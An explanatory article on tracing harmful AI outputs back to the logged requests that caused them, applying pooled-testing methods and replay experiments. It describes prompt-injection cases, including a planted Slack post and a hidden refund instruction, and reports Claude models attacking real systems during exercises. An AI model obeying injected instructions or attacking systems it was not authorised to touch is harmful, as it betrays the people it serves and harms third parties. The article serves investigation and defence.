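# Finding which logged requests caused a harmful output

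## When it is unclear which request caused an output

Companies that run AI models for other people usually keep a request log, which records what users or automated agents sent, normally with the output, time, session and account. A large provider's log can hold hundreds of millions of entries. When a model produces something harmful, such as a fraudulent message or an attack on a server, the provider wants to find the request that caused it, because it needs to know whom to warn or suspend and what to repair. Researchers call this task attribution or traceback. Much of the method comes from older fields, such as medical screening and software debugging, that also involve finding a few bad items among very many good ones.

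The search is often trivial. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) assumes a log that records the input, output, time, session identifier and account for every call to a model. With such a log and a copy of the harmful output, an employee can find the matching entry and read the request stored with it. An output is flagged when a person, a classifier or an outside party reports it as harmful. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) mentions reports from a developer's own testing, users, fact-checking systems and automatic attack detectors.

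The lookup requires a log. Some business customers use models under "zero data retention", which means the provider does not store their content. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines this arrangement with automated monitoring for misuse. Monitoring can raise an alarm as requests come in, but if the provider stored nothing, nobody can look up those requests later.

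### Four situations in which a lookup fails

Even a complete log may not show which request caused an output, for example when the output appears outside the provider's systems. Suppose an agent, meaning a program that lets a model act through tools such as a browser or a command line, floods a company's server with requests. The company sees the traffic but not the model calls behind it, and it may not know whose model is involved. The provider sees the calls and the accounts but not what the agent went on to do. In 2026 an agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in an evaluation it was running. Chocron and colleagues report that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and that the attack was attributed only when the two investigations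 connected.

An output may also depend on requests other than the one logged with it. The search assistant in Slack, a workplace chat service, draws on messages and documents that people have posted. Wang and colleagues describe how an attacker can post a crafted text in a public channel that misleads the model when it answers someone else. The log entry for the bad answer then shows an innocent employee's question. An agent's error can also surface several steps after it was made. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that surfaces only when later steps fail their tests. If a service keeps updating its model on what users send, earlier requests can also change later answers. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* by running the same requests with the updates on and off.

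In these cases, the investigator looks for the triggering request, a logged request without which the flagged output would not have occurred or would have been much less likely. In the Slack example, the triggering request is the attacker's post.

Sometimes nobody has flagged anything, and the log is too large to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters against biological-weapons content and the logging of anything those filters would have caught. One person reading an exchange a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,100 years to read them all.

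Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human turn instead. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful output from a model, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read the 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of conversations with a possible harmful use. This result is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed very little, which staff could not measure by reading only transcripts it had flagged.

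In the remaining situation, the checking itself creates the uncertainty. Suppose someone puts fifty requests into one prompt and asks a model whether any of them is harmful. This is a pooled test, which indicates whether the pool contains at least one harmful request but not which requests are harmful. A "no" clears all fifty at once, but after a "yes" somebody has to decide how to divide them for further checking. The economist Robert Dorfman posed this problem for blood samples in 1943.

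### Reading, matching and running again

Investigators have three kinds of test for narrowing down the suspects, and the results support different conclusions.

In a review test, a person or a model reads requests and judges them, as Sonnet 5 did with the contractor exchanges. A review can establish that a request has harmful content, but it is much less reliable for establishing who sent the request and why. Most of the 1,197 flagged transcripts presumably contained alarming biology, since the red-teamers were looking for it. Anthropic could set them aside because it knew where they came from.

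A match test searches the log for a known marker or for the text of the output. In an example from Chocron and colleagues, an investigator puts a made-up reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, into a support message that the suspect agent will read, notes the time, and asks the provider to search the sessions active around then. If the code appears in one session's input, that session received the message, and the log links it to an account. In their experiments with conversations, the search found every such code. A match therefore identifies the session and account the output came from, but not whether the account's owner set the agent up to do harm or a web page diverted it along the way.

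Matching also finds only what somebody already knows to look for. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, which publishes the company's enforcement figures, shows this for child sexual abuse material. From January to June 2026, Anthropic sent 12,614 reports to the American clearing house for such material after matching files to hashes, which are short fingerprints of known images. Another 2,018 reports came from a review test (in the sense used above), a classifier that judges material with no hash on file.

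Only a replay test gives direct evidence about cause. The investigator runs the system again on a chosen subset of the requests to see whether the flagged output recurs. In the Slack case, the investigator would remove the attacker's post, ask the employee's question again and compare the answers.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) illustrates the problem with a customer-service agent. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The call to the refund tool only carried out a decision made one step earlier, though someone reading the record may blame the call. Shah's method returns to each step in turn, lets the model choose again from there, and measures how often the refund still happens.

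A model's stated reasons can be misleading, even when they are in the record. In four incidents, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises that had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation, as the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. For a later alignment assessment, researchers re-ran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. Its behaviour did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack significantly lowered the attack rate of another model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own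 statements.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that, in general, a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. In the refund case, both the hidden instruction and an ordinary order lookup precede the refund. To find out which of them mattered, someone has to remove one and run the agent again.

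Measured accuracy gives some support to this view. Shah puts the best accuracy in naming the responsible step at about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents. *DoVer* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, went from 6% to 24% with better prompts. These are old models, and current ones may well do better. *DoVer* also finds uncertainty in the benchmark's labels, so some of the recorded errors may come from the labels rather than the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's argument doesn't depend on low scores. They accept attributions from a less demanding method, such as reading the logs, if somebody has validated it on a representative set of cases where the intervention was actually run. That seems right, since nobody can replay everything.

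A single changed answer in a replay proves little, because hosted models can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah repeats each run many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. For example, if it occurs in 18 of 20 runs with a request and in 2 of 20 without it, the request fits the "much less likely" part of the definition of a triggering request.

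The restored system may also differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 points, restored five copies of each, and let a fixed script continue with no model involved. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they departed from the original run in 9 cases when the environment's tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random-number generator, and once the researchers restored that too, every copy followed the original. The final score never changed, so the fault might have done no harm in practice, but an investigator who compared the replays only with each other would have missed it.

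The simplest replay design, which removes one item at a time, works poorly when several texts produce an output together or when different texts could each produce it alone, as Wang and colleagues note. If either of two requests would suffice, removing one leaves the output in place, so neither appears to be a cause. If the output needs both, removing either one stops it, so each appears to be wholly responsible. Some actions, such as paying out a real refund, are also unsafe to repeat, so Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools.

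Since replays take a lot of resources, it makes sense to use them on requests that a less demanding test has already flagged. In one set-up in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding faults in groups of agents, a method first picks out a step as the mistake, and the experimenters then replay the task and change the input to that step.

### One million requests, ten of them harmful

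The example log, invented to compare ways of searching, has *n* = 1,000,000 requests, of which *k* = 10 are harmful. The investigator does not know which requests are harmful, and normally would not know how many there are. The prevalence is the share of logged requests that are harmful, *k*/*n*, which is 1 in 100,000 in this log.

Two further quantities describe how well a test works. Sensitivity is the probability that the test is positive when a harmful request is present (many papers call it recall or the true-positive rate). The false-positive rate is the probability that it is positive when no harmful request is present. Neither tells an investigator how far to trust a positive result. For that one needs the precision, the share of named requests that are truly responsible. In the examples here every harmful request counts as responsible. With *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity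 and *f* for the false-positive rate, and with each request tested once on its own:

precision = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Suppose a log has 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The test would flag 9 of the 10 harmful requests and 99 of the 990 innocent ones. Of the 108 flagged requests, 9 would be harmful, so the precision would be about 8%.

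The same test on the example log again finds 9 harmful requests, but now it also flags 99,999 innocent ones. The test is as accurate as before, but the log has a thousand times more innocent requests. Naming an innocent request, session or account as the cause is a false attribution. At low prevalence, nearly every first suspicion is a false attribution unless a further test confirms it.

A small published error rate can also produce many false matches when the search covers many conversations. Chocron and colleagues also tested markers based on meaning and style instead of an exact code, so that they survive rewording. At one setting, their detector recovered 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of 180,000 unmarked ones, or about 2,700. A provider looking for a single marked conversation in a collection of that size would have to separate it from about that many false matches.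 If the provider searched only 200 sessions that were active at the right moment, there would be about three.

### What it costs to test many requests at once

Whether pooling reduces the total work depends on how the work per test changes with the size of the pool. Suppose the example log contains one harmful request instead of ten, and the tests make no errors. The investigator tests half the log to learn which half holds the harmful request, then repeats the process on that half until one request remains. This takes twenty tests, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. If each test takes the same amount of work however many requests it covers, the investigator does the work of twenty tests instead of up to a million.

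Suppose the compute needed for each test grows in proportion to the size of the pool, as it roughly does when a model has to read every word. The tests cover 500,000 requests, then 250,000, then 125,000 and so on, for a total of about a million. Together they take about as much compute as reading each request once.

Real tests fall between these extremes. A laboratory can run one blood test on a mixture of many samples. A replay needs one run whether the investigator has removed one request or half of them, though each run may be slow. Wang and colleagues report more than 100 seconds per output for TracLLM, an earlier method that repeatedly changes the input text and measures the effect. In Chocron and colleagues' marker search, the work grows with the number of sessions active in the chosen period, not with the size of the whole log. When a model reads the requests, pooling them avoids repeating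 the same text, such as instructions, in each call. If the instructions take 900 words and each request takes 100, the model reads 1,000 words per request when it reads them singly, but 118 when it reads them in a pool of fifty. With instructions of only 10 words, the same pool would reduce the reading by about 9%.

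## Pooling in two stages: Dorfman's blood tests of 1943

During the Second World War, the United States tested the blood of every man it called up for military service, to keep out those with syphilis. Most of the tests came back negative. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed that laboratories pool part of each man's blood sample with part of several others and analyse the mixture. A negative result would clear every man in the pool with a single analysis. After a positive result, the laboratory would analyse each man's sample separately. Each sample held enough blood for both analyses, so nobody had to give blood twice.

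An investigator can search a request log in the same way, by dividing it into pools, testing each pool once, and then testing every request in the positive pools individually. The tests within each stage don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time, and the search takes two rounds however long the log is.

Dorfman assumed that tests never give a wrong result. This was fairly reasonable for syphilis, since he reports that the analyses detected even very diluted traces of infection. *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) defends the assumption more generally, pointing out that people often consider a test for screening only if it rarely errs. A model that judges many requests at once may err much more often, and the errors add to the number of tests. The error-free case is still useful for comparing designs, because it shows the fewest tests each could need.

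### How large a pool should be

A pool of *g* requests always takes one test. If it contains a harmful request, it takes another *g* tests. Suppose each request is harmful with probability *p*, the prevalence, independently of the others. All *g* requests are then harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*g*, so the pool is positive with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*g*. The expected number of tests for the pool is 1 + *g* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*g*). Dividing by *g* gives the expected number of tests per request:

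1/*g* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*g*

When harmful requests are rare, a pool of *g* requests has roughly *g* times the chance *p* that a single request is harmful, so the average number of tests per request is about 1/*g* + *pg*. Larger pools reduce the first term, which is for first-stage tests, but increase the second, which is for individual tests. The two terms multiply to *p*, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. They are equal at *g* = 1/√*p*, which gives about 2√*p* tests per request.

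These are the best pool sizes for several prevalences, calculated from the exact formula. Most of the values also appear in Dorfman's paper or in Aldridge and Ellis's *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021).

| Prevalence | Best pool size | Expected tests per item |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 0.99 |
| 15% | 3 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.063 |
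| 0.001% (example log) | 317 | 0.0063 |

For the example log, this means about 6,300 tests instead of a million. Pools of 317 requests require 3,155 tests in the first stage. If the ten harmful requests lie in ten different pools, the second stage adds 3,170 tests.

The best pool size depends on the prevalence, which an investigator normally doesn't know. Dorfman had a similar difficulty, since the rate of syphilis among white recruits ranged from 0.51% in Wisconsin to 5.05% in Arizona. The best pool would have held about 15 men in Wisconsin and 5 in Arizona. But an investigator whose guess is wrong by a factor of ten, in either direction, needs less than twice as many tests as with the best design. In the example log, which has ten harmful requests, someone who expected 100 would use pools of 100, and someone who expected only one would use pools of 1,000. Either would need up to 11,000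 tests to find the ten.

### Splitting positive pools again

Dorfman's second stage is wasteful when harmful requests are very rare. A positive pool of 317 requests usually contains only one harmful request, yet the investigator tests all 317. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) describes an improvement that Sterrett made in 1957. The investigator tests the requests in a positive pool one at a time until they find a harmful one, then tests the rest together. With one harmful request in the pool, this takes about 160 tests on average instead of 317, which reduces the total for the example log to about 4,750.

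Both designs are adaptive: the investigator chooses later tests after seeing earlier results. With Dorfman's design, the investigator waits for results only once before choosing more tests, while with Sterrett's, they may have to wait after every test in a positive pool. A fixed design, with all pools chosen in advance, avoids this waiting but has to put requests in overlapping pools.

Pooling again within the positive pool is better still. Aldridge and colleagues credit the idea of repeatedly splitting a set to Sobel and Groll, who studied it in *Group Testing to Eliminate Efficiently All Defectives in a Binomial Sample* (1959).

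An investigator has 16 requests, numbered 1 to 16, and knows that exactly one is harmful. In this example, it is number 11. The investigator tests requests 1 to 8 together and gets a negative result, so the harmful request must be among 9 to 16. A test of 9 to 12 is positive, a test of 9 and 10 is negative, and a test of 11 is positive. Four tests are enough because each one halves the number of candidates, whether the result is positive or negative.

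Now suppose that requests 3 and 11 are harmful and that the investigator knows there are two harmful requests. With plain halving, the investigator finds one, sets it aside, and starts again on the other fifteen, which takes eight tests in total.

The investigator learns little from a positive result on the first test in this search, because a pool of eight is positive 77% of the time when two of the sixteen requests are harmful. In the example log, a pool of half a million requests is positive 99.9% of the time. Generalised binary splitting, which Hwang published in 1972, starts with a smaller pool. If *n* requests are unresolved and *k* of them are harmful, the pool size is the largest power of two that does not exceed (*n* − *k* + 1)/*k*. A negative result clears the whole pool. After a positive result, the investigator repeatedly halves the pool to find one harmful request, removes every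 request whose status is now known, and recalculates the pool size for the rest.

For sixteen requests with two harmful, the rule gives a first pool of four, which tests positive 45% of the time. Once the investigator has found request 3 and cleared 1 and 2, thirteen requests remain, one of them harmful, so the next pool holds eight.

| Test | Plain halving: requests tested | Result | Hwang's method: requests tested | Result |
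|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | positive | 1–4 | positive |
| 2 | 1–4 | positive | 1–2 | negative |
| 3 | 1–2 | negative | 3 | positive: 3 is harmful |
| 4 | 3 | positive: 3 is harmful | 4–11 | positive |
| 5 | 1, 2, 4–8 | negative | 4–7 | negative |
| 6 | 9–12 | positive | 8–9 | negative |
| 7 | 9–10 | negative | 10 | negative: 11 is harmful |
| 8 | 11 | positive: 11 is harmful | none | |

Hwang's method saves one test in this case, but it would also take eight tests if the harmful requests were 11 and 14.

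Plain halving takes up to 20 tests for each of the ten harmful requests in the example log, or about 200 in total. (If the investigator doesn't know how many there are, checking whether any are left takes eleven more.) Hwang's rule gives a first pool of 65,536 requests, which is negative about half the time. Finding a harmful request in a positive pool takes one test of the pool and sixteen to halve it, so finding all ten takes at most 170. Negative pools of that size add at most fifteen tests, because the log has no room for more, so the search takes at most 185 tests even if the investigator never changes the pool size.

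### The fewest tests that could possibly work

There is a limit on how much a cleverer design could improve on this. Each test has two possible results, so *T* tests can produce at most 2^*T* different sequences of results. If two different sets of harmful requests produced the same sequence, the investigator could not tell them apart. There must therefore be at least as many sequences as possible harmful sets. The number of ways to choose *k* harmful requests from *n* is *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!), and so

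*T* ≥ log2(*n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!))

Aldridge and colleagues call this the counting bound. If one of 16 requests is harmful, there are 16 possible sets, so finding the right one takes at least four tests, the same number that halving used. If two are harmful, there are 120 possible sets. Six tests can distinguish only 64, so the minimum is seven.

For the example log, the number of possible sets is about 10^60 divided by 10!, since the same ten requests could be listed in 10! orders. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 177.5, so any method needs at least 178 tests to be certain of finding the set. Hwang's method is therefore within seven tests of the minimum.

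Accepting a small risk of failure hardly lowers this minimum. With *T* tests, the chance of naming the right set is at most 2^*T* divided by the number of possible sets. For the example log, an investigator who stopped at 168 tests, ten short of the minimum, would name the right ten requests in at most about one of every 700 searches.

Dorfman's design uses many more tests, 6,300, but it needs only two rounds. Aldridge and Ellis explain that this mattered during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a laboratory test for the virus typically took four to six hours and many laboratories could fit only two rounds into a day. In practice, laboratories used Dorfman's design more than any other.

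An investigator can also choose something in between. Aldridge and colleagues describe a design with any chosen number of stages, and with five stages the numbers for the example log come out very neatly:

1. Divide the log into 100 pools of 10,000 requests. At most ten are positive.
2. Divide the requests in the positive pools, at most 100,000, into 100 pools of 1,000.
3. Divide what remains into 100 pools of 100.
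4. Divide what remains into 100 pools of 10.
5. Test the last 100 requests individually.

| Design for the example log | Tests at most | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every request individually | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Dorfman, pools of 317 | 6,325 | 2 |
| Five stages | 500 | 5 |
| Plain halving | about 200 | about 200 |
| Hwang's method | 185 | up to 185 |

Suppose each test is a replay that takes five minutes. Plain halving would take almost 17 hours, because the replays have to run one after another. Dorfman's design would take ten minutes, but only if the investigator could run more than 3,000 replays at once. The five-stage design would take 25 minutes with 100 replays running at a time, and it seems the most practical of the three.

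### When pools cannot be large

All these savings depend on large pools. The first test in plain halving covers half a million requests, and even Dorfman's pools hold 317. Laboratory equipment may not be able to mix so many samples. A model can read only a limited amount of text in one call, and may start to miss things well before that limit.

Suppose that a test can cover at most 25 requests. Every request has to be in at least one pool, so the first stage takes 1,000,000/25 = 40,000 tests. If the ten harmful requests lie in different pools, testing each request in the positive pools individually adds 250 tests, for a total of 40,250. Halving the positive pools instead adds about 50, for a total of 40,050, which saves only about half a percent of the tests.

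Raising the cap has a far larger effect. With 50 requests per pool, the first stage takes 20,000 tests, and Dorfman's second stage adds at most 500. An investigator with capped pools should therefore put more effort into finding a test that can handle larger pools than into improving the design. Shortening the log helps just as much. If the investigator knows that all the harmful requests arrived within a particular hour, and the log has only 10,000 requests from that hour, the first stage takes 400 tests with 25 requests per pool.

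The cap matters less at higher prevalence. According to Aldridge and Ellis, Dorfman's best pool size at a prevalence of 0.2% is 23, so a cap of 25 would not affect his design at that prevalence or above.

When a model reads the requests, the saving is smaller than the 40,000 tests suggest, because the model still has to read every request once. Dorfman's method required that testing a group be easier or more economical than testing its members separately. This was clearly true for blood, but the gain is small in a review test with short instructions.

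### Keeping an account's requests together

Dorfman's formula assumes that each item is harmful independently of the others. Requests in a log are often not independent, because someone who sends one harmful request may well send several. An investigator can use this by pooling requests from the same account together.

Aldridge and Ellis illustrate the effect with 15 people, two of them infected, in three pools of five. If the two are in different pools, the laboratory runs three pooled tests and ten individual ones, 13 in total. If they are in the same pool, it runs three pooled tests and five individual ones, 8 in total. A second infected person in a positive pool adds no tests, because the laboratory already has to test everyone in that pool.

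Suppose that the ten harmful requests in the example log came from two accounts, and that each account's requests fit into one pool of 317. Two pools would then be positive instead of ten, so the second stage would take 634 tests instead of 3,170, and the total would fall from 6,325 to 3,789. An investigator who expected this could use pools of about 700, which would reduce the total to about 2,800.

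The University of Cambridge did something similar when it used Dorfman's method to test students for COVID-19. It pooled samples from each "social bubble" of about eight students, who were likely to infect one another.

Grouping requests by account carries little risk. If someone spread ten harmful requests over ten accounts to avoid detection, the investigator would need at most the 6,325 tests that the design needs anyway. Other groupings, such as by session or by similar wording, may also work if harmful requests tend to fall in the same groups.

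Knowing about clusters also lowers the counting bound, because it rules out most of the possible harmful sets. Suppose the example log comes from 10,000 accounts with 100 requests each, and the investigator knows that exactly two accounts sent five harmful requests each. There are about 50 million ways to choose the two accounts and about 75 million ways to choose five requests from each, so the minimum falls from 178 tests to 78.

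To get near that minimum, Aldridge and colleagues suggest treating each group as a single item at first. With Hwang's method, an investigator could find the two accounts among the 10,000 in at most 27 tests, provided that a test could cover thousands of accounts at once. Using the method again on the two accounts' 200 requests would take at most 60 more tests, for a total of at most 87. Testing those requests individually instead would bring the total to 227, more than plain halving takes. A provider that only wants to know which accounts to suspend could stop after the first 27 tests.

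### When pooling stops paying

Pooling saves fewer tests as harmful requests become more common, because more pools test positive and need further tests. Dorfman's design stops saving tests at a prevalence *p* of about 31%. Pools of three work best near that point, and they take fewer tests than individual testing only if (1 − *p*)^3 is greater than 1/3, which means that *p* must be below 0.307. In Dorfman's table, pooling saves 28% of the tests at a prevalence of 15%, but only 1% at 30%.

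A cleverer design can do slightly better. Suppose the investigator tests requests in pairs. If a pair is negative, both requests are harmless. If it is positive, the investigator tests the first request. If that one is harmless, the second must be harmful and needs no test. If the first is harmful, it explains the positive result, so the investigator has learned nothing about the second and puts it back with the untested requests.

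Each pair takes one test, plus another if it is positive, so the expected number of tests is 1 + (1 − (1 − *p*)²), or 1 + 2*p* − *p*². The investigator resolves two requests unless the first is harmful, in which case only one, so the expected number resolved is 2 − *p*. Individual testing takes one test per request, so testing in pairs is better if

1 + 2*p* − *p*² < 2 − *p*

This holds when *p* is below (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. Peter Ungar proved in *The cutoff point for group testing* (1960) that above this prevalence, no design needs fewer tests on average than testing every item individually. His result assumes that items are harmful independently of one another, so pooling might still save tests when harmful items cluster together.

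The share of harmful requests in a whole log will almost never come close to 38%, but in a list of suspects it can. In the earlier example, a review flags 108 requests, 9 of which are harmful. At that prevalence of about 8%, Dorfman's best pool size is four, and confirming the suspects in pools takes about 59 tests instead of 108. If a better review produced a list in which half the requests were harmful, it would be better to test each one individually.

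## Pools fixed in advance: finding the clients that overload a server

Between 2008 and 2010, computer scientists proposed several fixed designs, with all pools chosen in advance, for finding the clients that overload a web service. *Live Baiting for Service-Level DoS Attackers* (Khattab, Gobriel and colleagues, 2008) proposed one called live baiting. Khattab's doctoral thesis, *A Defense Framework Against Denial-of-Service in Computer Networks* (2008), describes it in full and reports how it performed in simulation.

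In these attacks, some clients send so many requests that the service has too little capacity left for everyone else. Each request looks legitimate, so reading the requests would not identify the attackers. An overloaded server is equivalent to a positive pooled test, because at least one of its clients is probably an attacker, but the operator can't tell which one.

Live baiting divides the service's capacity into many virtual servers, which the operator monitors separately. Each virtual server is a pool, and its clients are the items in the pool. Each client may use only a random selection of the virtual servers and spreads its requests evenly across them. After a fixed interval, such as 90 seconds, the operator checks which virtual servers received more requests than they could handle. The operator then clears every client that used at least one virtual server that was not overloaded,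 and blocks the rest.

In *On detection of malicious users using group testing techniques*, Thai, Xuan and colleagues (2008) also looked for attackers through server performance instead of request content. They added a limit on the size of each pool, since a real server can handle only so many clients. *Detecting Application Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2010) developed this approach by placing the virtual servers inside each back-end machine and letting the overload thresholds change over time. Its simulations were preliminary, and Khattab's thesis covers the error rates of such a design more fully.

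### Decoding a small pool matrix

A table called a pool matrix describes a fixed design. It has a row for each pool and a column for each item, with a 1 wherever the item belongs to the pool. Khattab gives an example with ten clients and four pools, here labelled A to D:

| Pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
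| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | negative |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | negative |

The simplest way to decode the results is to clear every client that appears in a negative pool and treat the rest as attackers. Researchers call this method COMP, for "combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit". Pool B clears clients 1, 3, 7, 9 and 10, and pool D also clears 4 and 5. This leaves clients 2, 6 and 8, which are the three attackers in Khattab's example.

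COMP's answer was correct here by chance, because five different sets of attackers fit these four results. If client 8 had been the only attacker, for example, the results would have been the same, and COMP would have wrongly identified clients 2 and 6 as attackers.

A more cautious method, DD (for "definite defectives"), rules out the same clients but identifies a client only if it is the sole remaining candidate in a positive pool. Clients 2 and 8 remain in pool A, and clients 6 and 8 remain in pool C, so DD identifies no clients.

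Now suppose the operator had included a fifth pool, E, containing clients 3, 5 and 6. Its result would have depended on who the attackers were:

| Attackers | Result of pool E | COMP names | DD names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6 and 8 | positive | 2, 6 and 8 | 6 |
| 8 only | negative | 2 and 8 | 8 |

In the first case, the operator has already cleared clients 3 and 5, so client 6 must have made pool E positive. In the second case, pool E is negative, which clears client 6, so client 8 must have made pool C positive.

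If every test result is correct, COMP never misses a harmful item. A harmful item makes every pool that contains it positive, so it never appears in a negative pool and COMP never clears it. DD never labels a harmless item as harmful. A positive pool contains at least one harmful item, so if the investigator has correctly cleared all but one of its members, the remaining one must be harmful.

The harmful set therefore includes every client on DD's list and no client outside COMP's list. An investigator can run both methods on the same results without further tests. If the two lists match, they give exactly the harmful set, even if the investigator didn't know how many harmful clients to expect. If they differ, only the clients on COMP's list but not on DD's need further checking.

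### How many random pools are enough

For a log of *n* requests, *k* of them harmful, the investigator can fill the pools at random. Suppose each request goes into each pool with probability *q*, independently of everything else. A given pool clears a given innocent request if it contains that request and none of the *k* harmful ones, which has probability

*q*(1 − *q*)^*k*

Larger pools clear more requests when they are negative, but they are negative less often. The best compromise is *q* = 1/(*k* + 1), and the probability is then about 1/(*ek*), where *e* is about 2.718. An innocent request remains on COMP's list only if none of the *T* pools clears it. The expected number of false attributions is therefore about

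*n* × (1 − 1/(*ek*))^*T* ≈ *n* × exp(−*T*/(*ek*))

In the example log, *ek* is about 27.18, so the expected number of false attributions falls to one when *T* = 27.18 × ln(1,000,000), or about 376 tests (387 without the approximation). Each further 63 tests reduce it tenfold, so about 500 tests leave an expected 0.01. The five-stage design described earlier also takes up to 500 tests for this log, but it needs five rounds instead of the single round that random pools need.

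With 387 random pools, each harmful request is the only harmful one in about 15 pools, so DD will almost always identify all ten harmful requests. COMP flags the same ten and, on average, one harmless request.

Putting every request into the same number of pools cuts the number of tests by about a quarter. With 290 pools and each request in 20 of them, about half the pools are positive. An innocent request stays on COMP's list only if all 20 of its pools are positive, and the chance of that is about (1/2)^20, or one in a million. The list therefore again contains about one false attribution.

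A second round reduces the total number of tests further, even with the simpler random pools. After testing 294 random pools, COMP would flag about 38 requests, including the ten harmful ones. Testing those 38 individually then identifies the ten. This takes about 332 tests in two rounds, compared with up to 6,325 for Dorfman's design.

These figures assume the investigator knows *k*. If the log had 20 harmful requests instead of ten, the 387 random pools would leave about 5,200 false attributions instead of one, because far fewer pools would be negative. Overestimating *k* is much safer. An investigator who planned for 20 harmful requests would use about 763 pools, roughly twice as many as for ten, and would make almost no false attributions if there were only ten. Most of the methods in *Non-adaptive Group Testing* (Chan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2012) therefore need only an upper limit on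 the number of harmful items.

The results themselves also show whether the estimate was too low. In a design for ten harmful requests, about 61% of the pools should be positive. With 20 harmful requests, about 85% would be. Khattab uses this to correct the estimate. If the design assumed *d* attackers and a share *b* of the pools is positive, the number of attackers is about

ln(1 − *b*) / ln(1 − 1/(*d* + 1))

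The operator can then draw new pools for the corrected number. This makes live baiting partly adaptive, though each set of pools is still fixed before its tests begin.

### How live baiting performed in simulation

Khattab tested live baiting in a standard network simulator, with traffic patterns taken from records of real web use. The simulated service had 10,000 legitimate clients, who together started 20 sessions per second. In the main run, 100 attackers added 100 sessions per second, starting after 250 seconds. The design used 1,000 virtual servers and assumed the correct number of attackers. Khattab counted a virtual server as overloaded if it dropped more than ten requests in an interval, because counting all requests would have led to more false accusations when legitimate clients sent theirs in bursts.

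Without a defence, the average response time almost doubled. With live baiting, it jumped at first but came down at 340 seconds, when the first 90-second interval ended and the service blocked the clients on its list. Detection therefore took essentially one interval.

Shorter intervals would allow earlier detection, but they gave attackers too little time to overload all their virtual servers. With 30-second intervals, live baiting missed almost every attacker when there were few of them. COMP clears an attacker if even one of the attacker's pools is wrongly negative. If each attacker uses ten virtual servers and each server has a 95% chance of showing an overload, COMP will miss about 40% of the attackers. Longer intervals led to wrongly positive pools instead, because legitimate bursts had more time to push a virtual server over the threshold.

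With 90-second intervals and up to 50 attackers, live baiting missed almost no attackers and blocked fewer than 0.5% of the legitimate clients. That could still be almost 50 legitimate clients, about as many as there were attackers.

With 100 attackers, the share of legitimate clients blocked rose to about 12%. Khattab writes that the main run blocked "a few" legitimate clients, but 12% of 10,000 is about 1,200, or twelve for every attacker. His throughput figures are consistent with this, since legitimate requests reached only about 88% of their normal rate at the best interval length.

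Some of these errors were predictable, because the design had too few pools for so many attackers. With 1,000 pools, 100 attackers and 10,000 innocent clients, the formula for random pools gives about 255 false attributions even if every test result is correct. Reducing that to one would have taken about 2,500 pools. The actual number was several times higher than 255, which Khattab attributes to bursts of legitimate requests that made some test results wrong.

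Bursts also inflated the estimate of the number of attackers. When 630 of the 1,000 virtual servers were overloaded, the formula gave an estimate of about 100 attackers, but there were about 60. Overestimating is safer than underestimating because it leads the operator to use more pools than necessary.

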